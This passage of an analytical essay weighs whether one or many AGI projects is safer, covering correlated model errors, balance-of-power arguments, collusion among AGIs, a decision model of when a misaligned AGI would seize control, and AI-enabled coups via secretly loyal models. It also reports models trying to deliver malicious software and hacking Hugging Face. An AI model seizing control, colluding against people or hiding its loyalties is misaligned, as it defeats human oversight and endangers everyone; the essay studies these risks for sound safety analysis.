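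Correlation instead lowers the chance of safety if one aligned AGI is enough. The chance of safety falls from 0.99999 to 0.95, so the chance of disaster rises from one in 100,000 to one in 20. Building more AGIs would hardly help, since the chance that they all share a bad fate remains *r* × (1 − *p*), or 5%, however many there are. With *p* at 0.1, correlation reduces the chance of safety from 41% to 25%.

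Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply similar arithmetic to methods of making a single AI safe. If ten safety methods each fail 10% of the time, all ten will fail together once in ten billion cases when their failures are independent, but 10% of the time when their failures are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compare seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might make them fail, and tentatively conclude that many methods share weaknesses, though some differ a good deal. If rival developers choose from the same few methods, their AGIs will share those weaknesses.

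### How often language models fail together

Nobody can measure *r* for AGIs that do not exist, but in 2025 and 2026 several research groups measured how often today's language models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, using data from two public leaderboards. One covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, the other 71 models and 14,042 questions. The paper counted only questions that both models got wrong, because two good models will agree on most right answers anyway. Among the 349 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among the 71, the figures were 60% and 33%.

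Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since independent models would also tend to choose the most plausible wrong answer. A more worrying finding is that agreement on errors rose with accuracy, even among models from different companies with different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Without this correction, accurate models can seem alike by chance, since two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If the trend continues, AGIs from rival developers may be more alike than today's models.

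Majority votes are also less reliable when models make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven model families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, for example whether one followed from the other. The right answer to each of the 1,000 items was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. All nine models were wrong on 51 items. If they had made errors at the same rates but independently, the expected number would have been less than one. The majority of the nine was right 72% of the time, compared with the roughly 94% that Kohli calculated for independent errors.

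Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes with the formula k / (1 + (k − 1)c), where *k* is the number of models and *c* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, this gives about 2.2 effective votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation would never raise the number above 2.6. The test may exaggerate the problem, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" are debatable.

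When AGIs tend to fail in the same ways, the chance of a safe outcome can depend heavily on whether safety requires one aligned AGI or a majority. A benchmark of legal questions shows a similar gap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of fifteen models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A lone correct model is useful only if someone can tell which one it is. A lone aligned AGI would have the same problem if it needed people's help, though a strong enough one could protect them without being recognised.

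If one aligned AGI is enough to protect everyone, safety depends on how often all of them fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 open-ended mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1%. Because the 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 8%.

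Chen found that none of 130 multiple-choice science questions defeated every model, perhaps because with so many models at least one will guess right. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 such questions, every model failed on ten of them. The multiple-choice results are probably too reassuring, because an AGI in real use would face open-ended problems much more often than lists of options.

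Chen also proved that correlations between pairs do not determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three AGIs each have a one-half chance of failing. If their failures are independent, all three fail together one time in eight. Now suppose instead that either exactly one AGI fails or all three do, and that these four possible cases are equally likely. Each AGI still fails half the time, and any two still fail independently of each other, but all three now fail together one time in four. Testing rival AGIs two at a time could therefore miss a danger that appears only in the whole group.

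Choosing models from different families may do little to prevent shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with fifteen open-weight models. They used probes, which are simple programs that use a model's internal activity to classify claims as true or false. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted was 8.9% for different families and 9.8% for the same family. With another kind of probe, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

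Their formula explains why. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *a* and *b*, and their errors have correlation *c*, they both accept a given false claim with probability ab + c × √(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)). Only the second term depends on the correlation. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36. Both then accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but lowering each model's error rate to 15% instead reduces it to 6.8%. Similarly, making each AGI more reliable may improve safety more than making the AGIs different from one another.

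All these experiments concern wrong answers, and two AGIs could make the same mistakes in mathematics without having the same goals. There is less evidence about shared values. *Utility Engineering* (2025) estimated models' preferences from their choices between pairs of outcomes and found that larger models had more similar preferences, even across different kinds of model. It suggested overlapping training data as a likely cause. However, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model can rank countries differently depending on the setting in which people use it. A preference measured in one test may therefore poorly predict what the same model would do elsewhere.

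Misbehaviour also appears in models from more than one company. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) found that six of eight models sometimes tried to deliver malicious software to someone outside their assigned task. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that the theoretical causes of misalignment, such as rewards that do not match designers' goals, are not specific to one developer's training methods. It therefore asks developers to explain why misalignment found in a rival's model would not occur in their own.

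Together these findings make an *r* close to zero implausible, at least for AGIs built the way developers build language models now. They do not show whether *r* is nearer to 0.2 or 0.8. Many of the shared errors may reflect hard questions, and models that all get a hard question wrong need not all turn against their users.

### What the formulas leave out

The formulas treat all AGIs as equally powerful. If one of five controls more than half of the computing power, weapons and money, the other four may be unable to stop it, even together, and the chance of a safe outcome is again roughly that one AGI's *p*. Aligned AGIs may also be weaker than the rest, in which case they could lose even if they are the majority. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention a possible "alignment tax", a loss of capability caused by the constraints that keep a system aligned.

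Developers also differ in their chances of success. *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed* gives the example of one firm with a 10% chance of building an aligned AI and another with a 4% chance. If both release an AI and one aligned AI is enough for a safe outcome, the second firm raises the chance of safety from 10% to 13.6%. If both AIs must be aligned, the second firm lowers the chance to 0.4%.

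The two firms might do better by cooperating. In the example, the firm whose AI has a 10% chance of being aligned tests it before release, and more than half the time the results are bad enough to lower that chance below 4%. The firm would then prefer to let its rival go first. Having several developers could therefore make people safer even if only one AI was ever released, provided that the tests were reliable and the firms were willing to let a rival go first.

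The formulas also leave out time by assuming that all five AGIs are already present. The first might disable the others before they are ready. *The Polarity Problem* treats this as a race between attack and defence. In its simplest model, the leader needs time *A* to prepare an attack, and its rival is behind by *L* and needs time *D* to prepare a defence. The leader wins, and only one AGI remains, if *A* is less than *L* + *D*.

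Suppose the rival is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare its defence, while the leader's attack takes 30 days. The rival is ready on day 18, well before the attack is complete. Allowing for some uncertainty about each figure, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put the chance that only one AGI survives at about 0.3%. If the rival is instead 60 days behind and the attack takes 6 days, the leader is almost certain to win. The world would then be as safe as it would be with a single AGI, however many developers had been trying to build one.

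Having more AGIs makes such a victory harder in this model, because the leader has to defeat every rival. An AGI that does not know whether it is ahead also has more reason to defend itself and less reason to attack. The commenter on the draft expected more realistic models to favour the leader, because it could use its information and resources in many ways besides a single attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves warn that encouraging more AGI projects may not make people safer overall. More projects would shorten the gaps between rivals, but would also make it harder for humanity to decide against building power-seeking AGIs, or to find and disable them.

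Alignment can also be partial. Wu considers AIs that give some weight to human interests while also pursuing other goals. With a single such AI, people would have to accept whatever weight it gave them. With several, Wu argues, they could side with the more helpful ones and try to reform the rest. Wu even thinks people might survive among AIs that were all hostile, if some blocked others' plans for their own reasons. If Wu is right, the chance of safety with many AGIs could be higher than any of the three formulas gives. But five partly aligned AGIs could all neglect the same human interest, leaving people with no better AGI to side with.

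Finally, *p* may itself depend on the number of developers, because competition may leave each of them less time for safety work. Suppose a developer without rivals would succeed with probability 0.9, and competition among five lowers each developer's chance. If their AGIs are independent and one aligned AGI is enough, five are safer than one as long as *p* stays above about 0.37. If a majority must be aligned, *p* must stay above about 0.75. If one is enough but the AGIs succeed or fail together half the time, *p* must stay above about 0.80. If all five must be aligned, competition would have to make developers more careful, raising *p* to about 0.98, for five to be as safe as one.

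## Whether rival AGIs would keep one another in check

Several AGIs might keep people safe even if none of them was reliably aligned, as long as none could defeat the rest. An AGI that tried to seize control would threaten all the others, so they would have their own reasons to stop it. This is the balance-of-power argument, named after the tendency in international relations for states to ally against any state that becomes too strong.

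### Where the argument comes from

Omohundro (2009), in *Creating a Cooperative Future*, compared a society of humans and AIs to a living body, in which the immune system destroys cells that turn cancerous. Human societies deal with criminals through police and courts. In the society he proposed, AIs would monitor one another, groups of them would enforce the rules, and no individual could exceed a set level of power. Members would also punish those who failed to punish rule-breakers. This last rule matters because each AGI would prefer to leave the burden of stopping a dangerous rival to others.

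Goertzel and Pitt applied the idea to a community of AGIs with roughly similar ethics. If one began to behave badly, the others could correct it. They compared this to BitTorrent, a file-sharing network whose programs guard against users who download without contributing. Such networks stay healthy as long as most members behave as the designers intended. However, a community like this corrects whichever member differs from the rest, so if most of the AGIs had bad values, they might correct the only one that cared about people.

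The argument reached a wider public in December 2015, when Elon Musk and Sam Altman told the journalist Steven Levy why they had founded OpenAI. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, quotes the interview at length. Asked to choose between a few AIs and many, Musk said "we think probably many is good". He also wanted AI to act as an extension of individual human will. Levy asked whether giving the technology away would help a villain, "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that people keep villains in check because most people are good and are stronger together, and he expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He added that if a single AI had a billion times the power of anything else, nothing could counteract it once it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

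Besides a balance of power, Altman's version assumes that most AIs will do what their users want and that most users are good. In the purest form of the argument, AGIs would resist a would-be ruler even if they were all selfish.

OpenAI's founders also had a narrower motive. In a May 2015 message in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it seemed good for someone other than Google to do it first. A person could accept this reasoning and still prefer a single AGI.

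Suppose five AGIs control 32%, 20%, 18%, 16% and 14% of the world's computing power, and the outcome of a conflict depends only on computing power. The leader could defeat any one of the others, but it has less than half the computing power of the other four combined. If it attacked the weakest, the remaining three could foresee that it would be stronger when it turned on them, so they would have good reason to form a coalition with the weakest at once. European states formed similar coalitions against Louis XIV and Napoleon. AGIs might form them faster, since they could exchange information almost instantly.

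Coalitions do not always form in time or hold together. In ancient China, the state of Qin conquered its six main rivals one after another between 230 and 221 BC, although they had sometimes allied against it. A leading AGI could likewise bribe some of its rivals to stay out of a conflict, or persuade each that another would be attacked first.

### How equal the AGIs must stay

Goertzel and Pitt themselves identified the most obvious weakness of a society of AGIs, which is that it offers no protection if one member suddenly becomes far more intelligent and changes its ethics at the same time. The others might want to stop it but would no longer be able to.

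Adding rivals does less to check a leader than one might expect. By the earlier formula, a leader that is *L* weeks ahead is 2^(L/d) times as capable as each rival, where *d* is the doubling time in weeks. If the rivals' capabilities add up, a coalition needs more than 2^(L/d) members to outweigh the leader. The table applies this to a 13-week lead.

| Time for capability to double | Leader's capability relative to one rival | Rivals needed to outweigh it |
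|---|---|---|
| 52 weeks | 1.19 | 2 |
| 13 weeks | 2 | 3 |
| 4 weeks | 9.5 | 10 |
| 1 week | 8,192 | 8,193 |

Doubling the number of rivals offsets only one extra doubling time in the leader's head start. A handful of AGIs could contain any one of them at the slow pace in the first row, but no realistic number could do so at the fast pace in the last row.

The capabilities of weaker AGIs may not add up at all when they join forces against a stronger one. A hundred ordinary chess players who pool their ideas will usually lose to a grandmaster. But if defence is easier than attack, the coalition may not need to be more capable than the stronger AGI.

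The leader may also grow faster than its rivals. In the five-AGI example, suppose the leader's power doubles every month and the others' every two months. The coalition starts with more than twice the leader's power but loses its advantage in just over two months. It would therefore have to act early, perhaps before the leader had done anything wrong.

*Should AI Be Open?* argues, as Yudkowsky did, that an AI might improve suddenly. On the essay's imagined scale of intelligence, a cow scores 90, a chimpanzee 99 and a modern human 100, and an AI might cross the small gap between chimpanzee and human quickly. Giving everyone an AI would then do little good, because soon after the first useful one appeared, nobody would really control any of them.

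*A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to the essay, argues that such a leap is unlikely because intelligence depends on knowledge as well as computing resources, and an AI needs time to gain knowledge by interacting with the world. An early human-level AI would also be hard to hide because of these interactions and its use of resources, and other AIs would be good at finding it.

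The essay's scale is only an illustration, so it cannot show how fast an AI would improve. The reply is more convincing for fields that require slow experiments, such as medicine, than for mathematics or programming, where an AI can check much of its work on a computer. An AGI could therefore gain a dangerous lead in hacking while staying close to its rivals in biology.

Goertzel and Pitt partly answered their own worry by arguing that, in a large network of similar AGIs, a rebel would have to take over resources the others held, and they might respond before it succeeded. They would be more likely to notice in time if they could inspect one another's minds. The ideal would be a system like Cyc, a long-running project that stores knowledge as explicit logical statements in a shared vocabulary, so that each copy could follow another's reasoning. But they admitted that most AGI researchers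 doubted a fully explicit system could reach advanced AGI with affordable computing power. Their own design, OpenCog, mixed explicit statements with less readable forms of knowledge, and they planned a translation system to help its copies understand one another. Today's language models are much further from the ideal, because most of their knowledge is spread across billions of numbers.

*Should AI Be Open?* also poses a dilemma for anyone who relies on a balance among AIs. If AI develops slowly, a government will notice when someone becomes even a quarter as powerful as it is and will probably step in, so rival AIs are hardly necessary. If an AI can become strong enough to defeat the American military before the government notices, rival AIs may not have time to respond either. The balance would matter mainly if an AGI grew too fast for officials to respond but slowly enough for other AGIs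 to do so.

That intermediate case is plausible, since governments act slowly and AGIs may not. The dilemma also assumes that the government is independent of the AGI and wants to restrain it. If the government owned the leading AGI, or could not function without it, only rivals elsewhere could provide a check.

### Agreements against people

Even equally powerful AGIs would not protect people if they all agreed to act against humans. An agreement among enough AGIs to overpower the rest would be sufficient.

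Economists have studied a similar problem among companies that fix prices. In a standard model, *n* identical sellers can share a monopoly profit in every period. Any seller can instead undercut the others and take the whole profit once, after which competition reduces everyone's profit to zero. Suppose a seller values a dollar of profit in the next period at *δ* dollars now. Keeping to the agreement is then at least as profitable as cheating if (1/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ 1, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

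Two sellers can therefore collude if *δ* is at least 0.5, five if it is at least 0.8 and a hundred if it is at least 0.99. More rivals make collusion harder, which supports the case for many AGIs. But patience makes collusion easier, and an AGI that expected to operate for centuries might be extremely patient. The model also assumes that every seller notices cheating immediately, which is more realistic for AGIs that watch one another constantly than for companies.

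AGIs might also be able to trust one another in ways that people cannot. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes AIs that can read one another's code. If each could verify how another would respond to a request, they could cooperate where uncertainty would otherwise prevent it. The essay presents this as a benefit, since AI assistants could make binding agreements for the people they serve. The same ability would let AGIs make binding agreements against people, and Bostrom warns that advanced AIs may have more effective ways to coordinate than humans do.

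Omohundro described another way for AIs to cooperate. If two players know exactly how many rounds a game will last, each has reason to betray the other in the last round, then in the one before it, and so on back to the start. He cited a theorem showing that players with limited reasoning ability can still cooperate, and suggested that they use up their processing power sending signals to each other, so that neither has enough left to count the rounds and plan a betrayal for the last one. He meant this as a way to keep peace among AIs, but it would work equally well for AIs conspiring with each other.

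There are also reasons to expect such conspiracies to fail. Once the AGIs had overthrown people, they would no longer need one another, so each would have to fear that its partners would then turn on it. People could exploit this fear by rewarding any AGI that exposed the plan. The offer would work best while people were still clearly in control, because an informer would have to believe that people could protect it and would keep their promise.

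A general ban on agreements between AGIs would not solve the problem, because it would also ban coalitions against a would-be ruler. Omohundro therefore wanted to prevent only "certain kinds of collusion". Distinguishing those kinds from others would require close monitoring of systems that might be cleverer than their monitors. He expected people to need AIs to design the safeguards, and noted that they would have to be able to trust those AIs. At least a few trustworthy AIs would therefore have to exist before people could build a system meant to reduce the need for trust.

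AGIs could also act together without any agreement. Today's language models make correlated errors, which suggests that AGIs might share flaws. A shared flaw could lead them all to turn against people in the same circumstances.

### Damage to bystanders

If AGIs did check one another, they might do so by fighting. Omohundro thought that in a conflict each AI would make its structure and behaviour so complex that its rivals would have to waste resources observing and predicting it. He called the result "Mutually Assured Distraction", after the mutually assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Everyone would lose, so they would all have an incentive to make peace.

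Omohundro also thought that weaker AIs might survive alongside stronger ones, because it can be much easier to pose a problem than to solve it. For example, a computer can multiply two enormous prime numbers in an instant, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. A weak AI could use such problems to protect its secrets from a strong one. This depends on the widely believed but unproved assumption that some problems are far harder to solve than to check. The method is also better suited to protecting information than physical resources. It cannot stop a rival from cutting off the weak AI's electricity, or protect the food and clean air that people need.

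The losses from a conflict may not prevent it if each AGI believes it is likely to win. Suppose two AGIs are competing for resources worth 100. The winner of a fight would take everything, but each side would lose 10 by fighting. If both know that the first has a 60% chance of winning, the first expects to gain 50 from a fight and the second expects to gain 30. Any division that gives the first between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting. Now suppose the first thinks its chance is 80% and the second thinks its own chance is 60%. The first will demand at least 70 and the second at least 50, so no division of the 100 can satisfy both.

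Mistakes of this kind become more likely when each side hides its strength. The concealment that Omohundro expected could therefore cause wars, even though the losses from war were supposed to encourage peace. If the AGIs do not care about people, harm to people will not affect their decision. In the example, a fight in which humanity lost 500 would be exactly as attractive to them as one in which it lost nothing.

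AGIs could also do great damage without fighting. Bostrom gives the example of the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another. Those programs were very simple, and he expects AIs that can plan and reason strategically to have additional ways of failing together. Share prices were able to recover most of their loss because little had physically changed, but a similar failure among AGIs that ran power stations or weapons might do permanent harm.

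*Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that states with weapons that could destroy civilisation might attack first if they believed one project was about to take over the world. It counts this as a danger of a single AGI, but the danger is just as serious for a balance of power, which works only if rivals stop any project from taking over in time. If they have two months before the leader becomes unstoppable, a false alarm could start a war.

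### Whom the balance would protect

Bostrom doubts that competition among AIs would do much for people. He compares them to early modern humans, who competed with one another without any one of them ruling the world. That competition did little to help the other hominid species, which are all now extinct.

Even if competition stops any one AGI from taking everything, many AGIs may still take everything between them, and people would lose control as completely as they would to one. The AGIs would not need to conspire. Each might acquire a little more land, energy and political influence every year, while its rivals defended only their own holdings.

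A balance of power can even encourage the strong to divide up the weak. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria split Poland among themselves, partly so that none of them would gain more than the others. The partitions preserved the balance among the three but removed Poland from the map for more than a century.

Bostrom also compares the AIs to the powerful states of seventeenth-century Europe, and human populations to little principalities hoping for safety by joining a strong coalition. This is less bleak than the case of the hominids. Some small principalities lasted for centuries, partly because a great power often preferred a weak neighbour to a rival on the same land. But the Thirty Years' War killed millions of people in central Europe, many of them subjects of states too small to defend themselves. Those states could at least offer an ally soldiers, taxes and fortresses,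 whereas people might have little to offer an AGI that could do all their work better.

Bostrom also considers a more attractive scenario, in which AIs with different goals compete for human customers and investors as companies do now. None is strong enough to seize control, so each has to offer people a good deal. But companies compete under laws that a state enforces. He questions how long the balance would last, and how people would fare, without a state powerful enough to regulate the AIs. If such a state did exist, much of people's safety would come from it.

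A state would probably need obedient AGIs of its own to enforce laws against other AGIs, so the alignment problem would remain. *Should AI Be Open?* similarly criticizes Levy and Altman for discussing who would "use" a superhuman AI as if it were a microwave oven. The essay thinks that having anyone in usable control of the first superintelligence, even someone malicious, would be more than people have a right to expect.

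Ben Goertzel favours having many AGIs, but he writes in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* that decentralisation rules out some dangers and allows others. He prefers a carefully designed network to an uncoordinated mass of open-weight models. He points out that anyone who has a model's weights can train away its tendency to defend people. AGIs that protect people at first might therefore stop doing so.

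Goertzel sets a lower standard than full alignment. An AGI may have strange goals, provided it never destroys humanity or treats people with great cruelty. In a world of many AGIs, he wants all of them to meet this standard, but the chance that they all do still falls as their number grows.

### Whether rivalry would make AGIs strike early

A misaligned AGI with no rivals could wait for years until it was certain to defeat people. An AGI with rivals might have to act sooner, before a rival won or destroyed it. Some people find this reassuring, because a hasty attack is more likely to fail and would warn everyone of the danger.

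*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* models an AGI that receives a reward *r* in each period and that people shut down with probability *p* per period. The AGI values a reward in the next period at a fraction *γ* of the same reward now. If it cooperates, its expected reward is r / (1 − γ(1 − p)). If it seizes control, it loses *C* once and then receives *r* in every later period, so seizing control is worth γr / (1 − γ) − C.

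With *γ* at 0.99 and *p* at 0.01, cooperating is worth about 50*r* and seizing control is worth 99*r* minus the cost. A misaligned AGI would therefore seize control unless doing so cost more than about 49*r*. The paper assumes that every attempt succeeds, and its theorems apply only to a single AGI.

The model is easy to extend to failed attempts and rivals. If we ignore the cost and assume that a failed attempt leaves the AGI with nothing, an AGI without rivals would need about a 51% chance of success to prefer attacking. If rivals destroy the AGI with a probability of 5% per period, cooperating is worth only about 14.5*r*, because the AGI no longer expects to last long. A 15% chance of success is then enough to make attacking worthwhile, provided that a successful attack would also defeat the rivals.

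The result is very different if the rivals would survive the attack. Even a successful AGI would then be in constant danger, so control would be worth only about 16*r*, and the AGI would need a 92% chance of success to justify attacking. In this model, rivalry encourages a reckless attack only when the attack can also remove the rivals.

An AGI can also choose when to attack. Suppose the only AGI today has a 1% chance of defeating people, and that any AGIs that exist when people are defeated will then fight one another with equal chances of winning. If its chance of defeating people grows by half each year while the number of AGIs doubles, after five years it will have a 7.6% chance of defeating people but 31 rivals. Its overall chance of winning will be only 0.24%, so it has a better chance if it attacks now. If its chance of defeating people doubles each year while the number of AGIs grows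 by half, its overall chance after five years will be about 4%, so it has a better chance if it waits.

The weakest and slowest AGIs would therefore have the most reason to attack early, and would also be the easiest to defeat. People might see a series of clumsy attempts before a capable AGI was ready, and could respond by improving security or halting development. This is an advantage over a world in which one AGI waits quietly until it cannot fail.

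But each attempt carries some risk, and the risks add up if people change nothing between attempts. Even a failed attempt could kill many people. The value of the warning depends on how quickly people act on it, and OpenAI has admitted that it could have reacted sooner when its models hacked Hugging Face, which is not encouraging. If people dealt only with the clumsy AGIs, they might also wrongly feel safe while the patient ones remained.

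A clever AGI could use warnings for its own purposes. It might provoke a weaker rival into a limited attack so that frightened governments banned new AGIs but allowed existing ones that seemed safe to keep running. The ban would then protect the most dangerous AGI from competition.

The argument for early attacks also assumes that AGIs cannot settle their differences. If they could make reliable agreements, they might divide the future in proportion to their strength and wait together until they were ready. The hope that AGIs will reveal themselves by attacking too soon therefore depends on distrust between them, which also makes wars among them more likely.

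### Several AGIs from one developer

If people wanted a balance of AGIs, competition between companies might be a poor way to create it. Companies start at different times and have different amounts of money and computing power, so one of their AGIs could easily become dominant. Bostrom's alternative, a single developer that builds several AIs, would make the balance easier to keep. The developer could give each AI the same computing power, upgrade them all on the same day and have each one watch the others.

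The drawback is that the AIs might share a flaw in their controls, as Bostrom saw with copies of a single template. A shared flaw would also make them worse at monitoring one another, because an AI might not recognise a fault that it shared.

The developer could give its AIs different goals, but Bostrom notes that an AI with a goal different from the developer's would not work purely in the developer's interest. Independent developers would give their AIs different goals without any special effort. Different goals might discourage the AIs from conspiring but would not fix a flaw shared by their controls. If that flaw freed all the AIs at once, people would face several uncontrolled AIs with different goals.

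The balance among the AIs would also depend on their developer, which could switch off all but one. Goertzel and Pitt mention the related view that a community of AGIs may amount to a single AGI with a community inside it. That description fits best when one organisation designs, runs and upgrades every member.

The formula for AGIs that share one fate gives a rough idea of how much similarity might reduce safety. Suppose one developer, free from competition, builds five AGIs that each have a 90% chance of being aligned, and that one aligned AGI is enough to protect people. If the AGIs share one fate 90% of the time, the chance of safety is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.99999, or about 91%, barely above the 90% for a single AGI. Five rival developers whose AGIs share one fate only half the time would reach the same 91% if each AGI had an 82% chance of being aligned. Greater variety could therefore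 make up for somewhat less careful work, but not if competition lowered each developer's chance of success below about 82%.

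## Who would control a single AGI

In the calculations so far, an AGI counts as safe if it is aligned with people in general. If the only AGI is aligned with its owner alone, everyone else's safety depends on the owner's orders.

### Obedience and good use

In Bostrom's terms, the makers of an obedient AGI have solved the control problem but perhaps not the political problem, because whoever commands the AGI may misuse it.

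As a rough illustration, suppose the makers have a 90% chance of solving the control problem and, if they do, a 70% chance that the people in command use the AGI well. The chance of a good outcome is then 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. If the makers were certain to solve the control problem, this would rise to only 70%, whereas raising the chance of good use to 90% would bring it to 81%.

Progress on making an AGI obey its owner can make the political problem worse, because it removes an obstacle to a tyrant: an AGI that sometimes refuses orders. An honest owner would find such refusals only a nuisance.

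Who would control a single AGI may depend on what is scarce when it arrives. If everyone knows the algorithms and computing power is the bottleneck, Bostrom expects influence to follow existing wealth and political power, since money buys computers and governments can partly control them. If hardware is plentiful and only one idea is missing, a small group could find that idea and gain control of the future. In 2017 he thought it was unclear which bottleneck would matter more.

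### One Western project instead of several

Governments could also determine who controls a single AGI by merging the existing projects. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, compares one Western project with several on racing, security against theft and the concentration of power.

A merger would end the race between Western companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. Regulation could also slow the companies without merging them. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's computing power might lengthen the American lead and leave time to pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might pool its own efforts in response, and a large state project in the West might be slow and bureaucratic. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically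 awkward to pause.

The evidence on theft is just as mixed. Anyone who steals an AGI's trained parameters can run it. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could probably use the government's best protection. It would also be a more tempting target, and serious attacks might begin earlier, before its defences were ready. Forethought expects a merger to protect better against minor thieves than against China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have a stronger motive to do so.

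It is clearer that a merger would concentrate power. The merged project would have the resources of several companies and no Western rivals with the expertise to expose its misconduct. It would not have to sell its best systems to keep its customers, so the rest of the world would probably have weaker AI. It would also become more entangled with the American government because, as Forethought points out, there is only one president, who can work more closely with one project than with five. The project would gain access to the state's resources, and the project and the government would each be less able to restrain the other.

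Forethought considers it "very unclear" whether a merger would be good or bad, but guesses that it would probably be harmful because it would concentrate power. It calls its analysis a rough research note and says the guess could be wrong if separate companies prove impossible to secure, regulators fail to restrain them, China cannot keep up with a merged project, or someone designs a single project with convincing safeguards. It also thinks that how well a project is run matters more than how many projects there are.

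Whether to support a merger also depends on how likely misaligned AI is to cause a catastrophe, so people who agree entirely about the danger of concentrated power could still disagree. The note puts the chance of such a catastrophe below 10%, which is lower than many estimates. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a merger would cut that chance by a fifth but add three percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who starts from a 10% chance of catastrophe would expect it to fall by two points and the chance of dictatorship to rise by three, so they should oppose the merger. Someone who starts from 50% would expect a ten-point fall and should support it. The two effects balance at 15%. Forethought, however, doubts that a merger would reduce the danger from misalignment by much.

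Some people support an early merger because they think one is inevitable and would rather shape it than have it forced on them in a crisis. Forethought is not convinced that a merger is inevitable. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. A government can also direct companies through contracts without merging them. To stop the leader from getting too far ahead, regulators could require it to sell its rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one.

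### How an AGI could help its owner seize power

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and some of them may refuse to obey. In 1973 the American attorney general resigned rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check on power by doing the work of everyone who might refuse.

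They estimate that by 2030 the biggest AI company could run between one million and ten billion human-level AI workers, if AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does. The company might have enough hardware by then for about 10^23 calculations a second, and estimates for a human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. A head of state could use these AI workers to replace civil servants, and a general could use them to replace troops. A coup might not need many troops. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because the rest of the army stayed out of the way.

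An AI can also have a *secret loyalty*, meaning it appears to serve one institution while working for somebody else. Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of an AI project are most likely to create one. If AIs do most of the project's research, a secretly loyal generation could pass its loyalty to the next, until AIs with the same loyalty were working throughout the government and the army.

This would be very difficult today because it would take a lot of technical work by people who might notice and object. Detection may also improve. In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, auditors who could see a model's training data discovered its hidden objective, but a team that could only question the model did not. Detection therefore depends heavily on whether a project gives outsiders access to its training data.

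The leaders might not need to place AIs in the army if they alone could use the best ones for hacking, weapons design and political strategy. Davidson gives a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of AI progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. In that case, a project that kept its newest models to itself for a few months could be years ahead of everyone meant to oversee it.

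Davidson and colleagues see a serious risk of a coup even with several projects, but a greater one with a single project. No outside body would know enough to audit the leading project's AIs, and no rival would have AIs that could monitor them. The government and the army would also buy all their AI from one supplier, so a secret loyalty in that supplier's AI could compromise all their AI systems at once.

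More projects also mean more leaders who might attempt a coup. Suppose the head of a single project has a 10% chance of wanting to seize power and, in that case, a 50% chance of succeeding, which makes the total risk 5%. With five equally ambitious heads, the total risk is lower than that only if competition from rivals cuts each one's chance of success below about 10%. That seems plausible if the projects are evenly matched, but less so if one is far ahead.

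None of this requires misaligned AI, although a coup could also let a misaligned AI take over. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, argued that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it with that power and cannot easily use other people to control it. A ruler who had dismissed everyone disloyal might then find that the AIs were disloyal too.

Davidson and colleagues argue persuasively that an AGI would make such a coup possible, but they do not show how probable one is. Their whole argument concerns AI far more capable than today's, nobody has attempted such a coup, and they make no claim about how many leaders would want to try.

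### The corrupting effect of power

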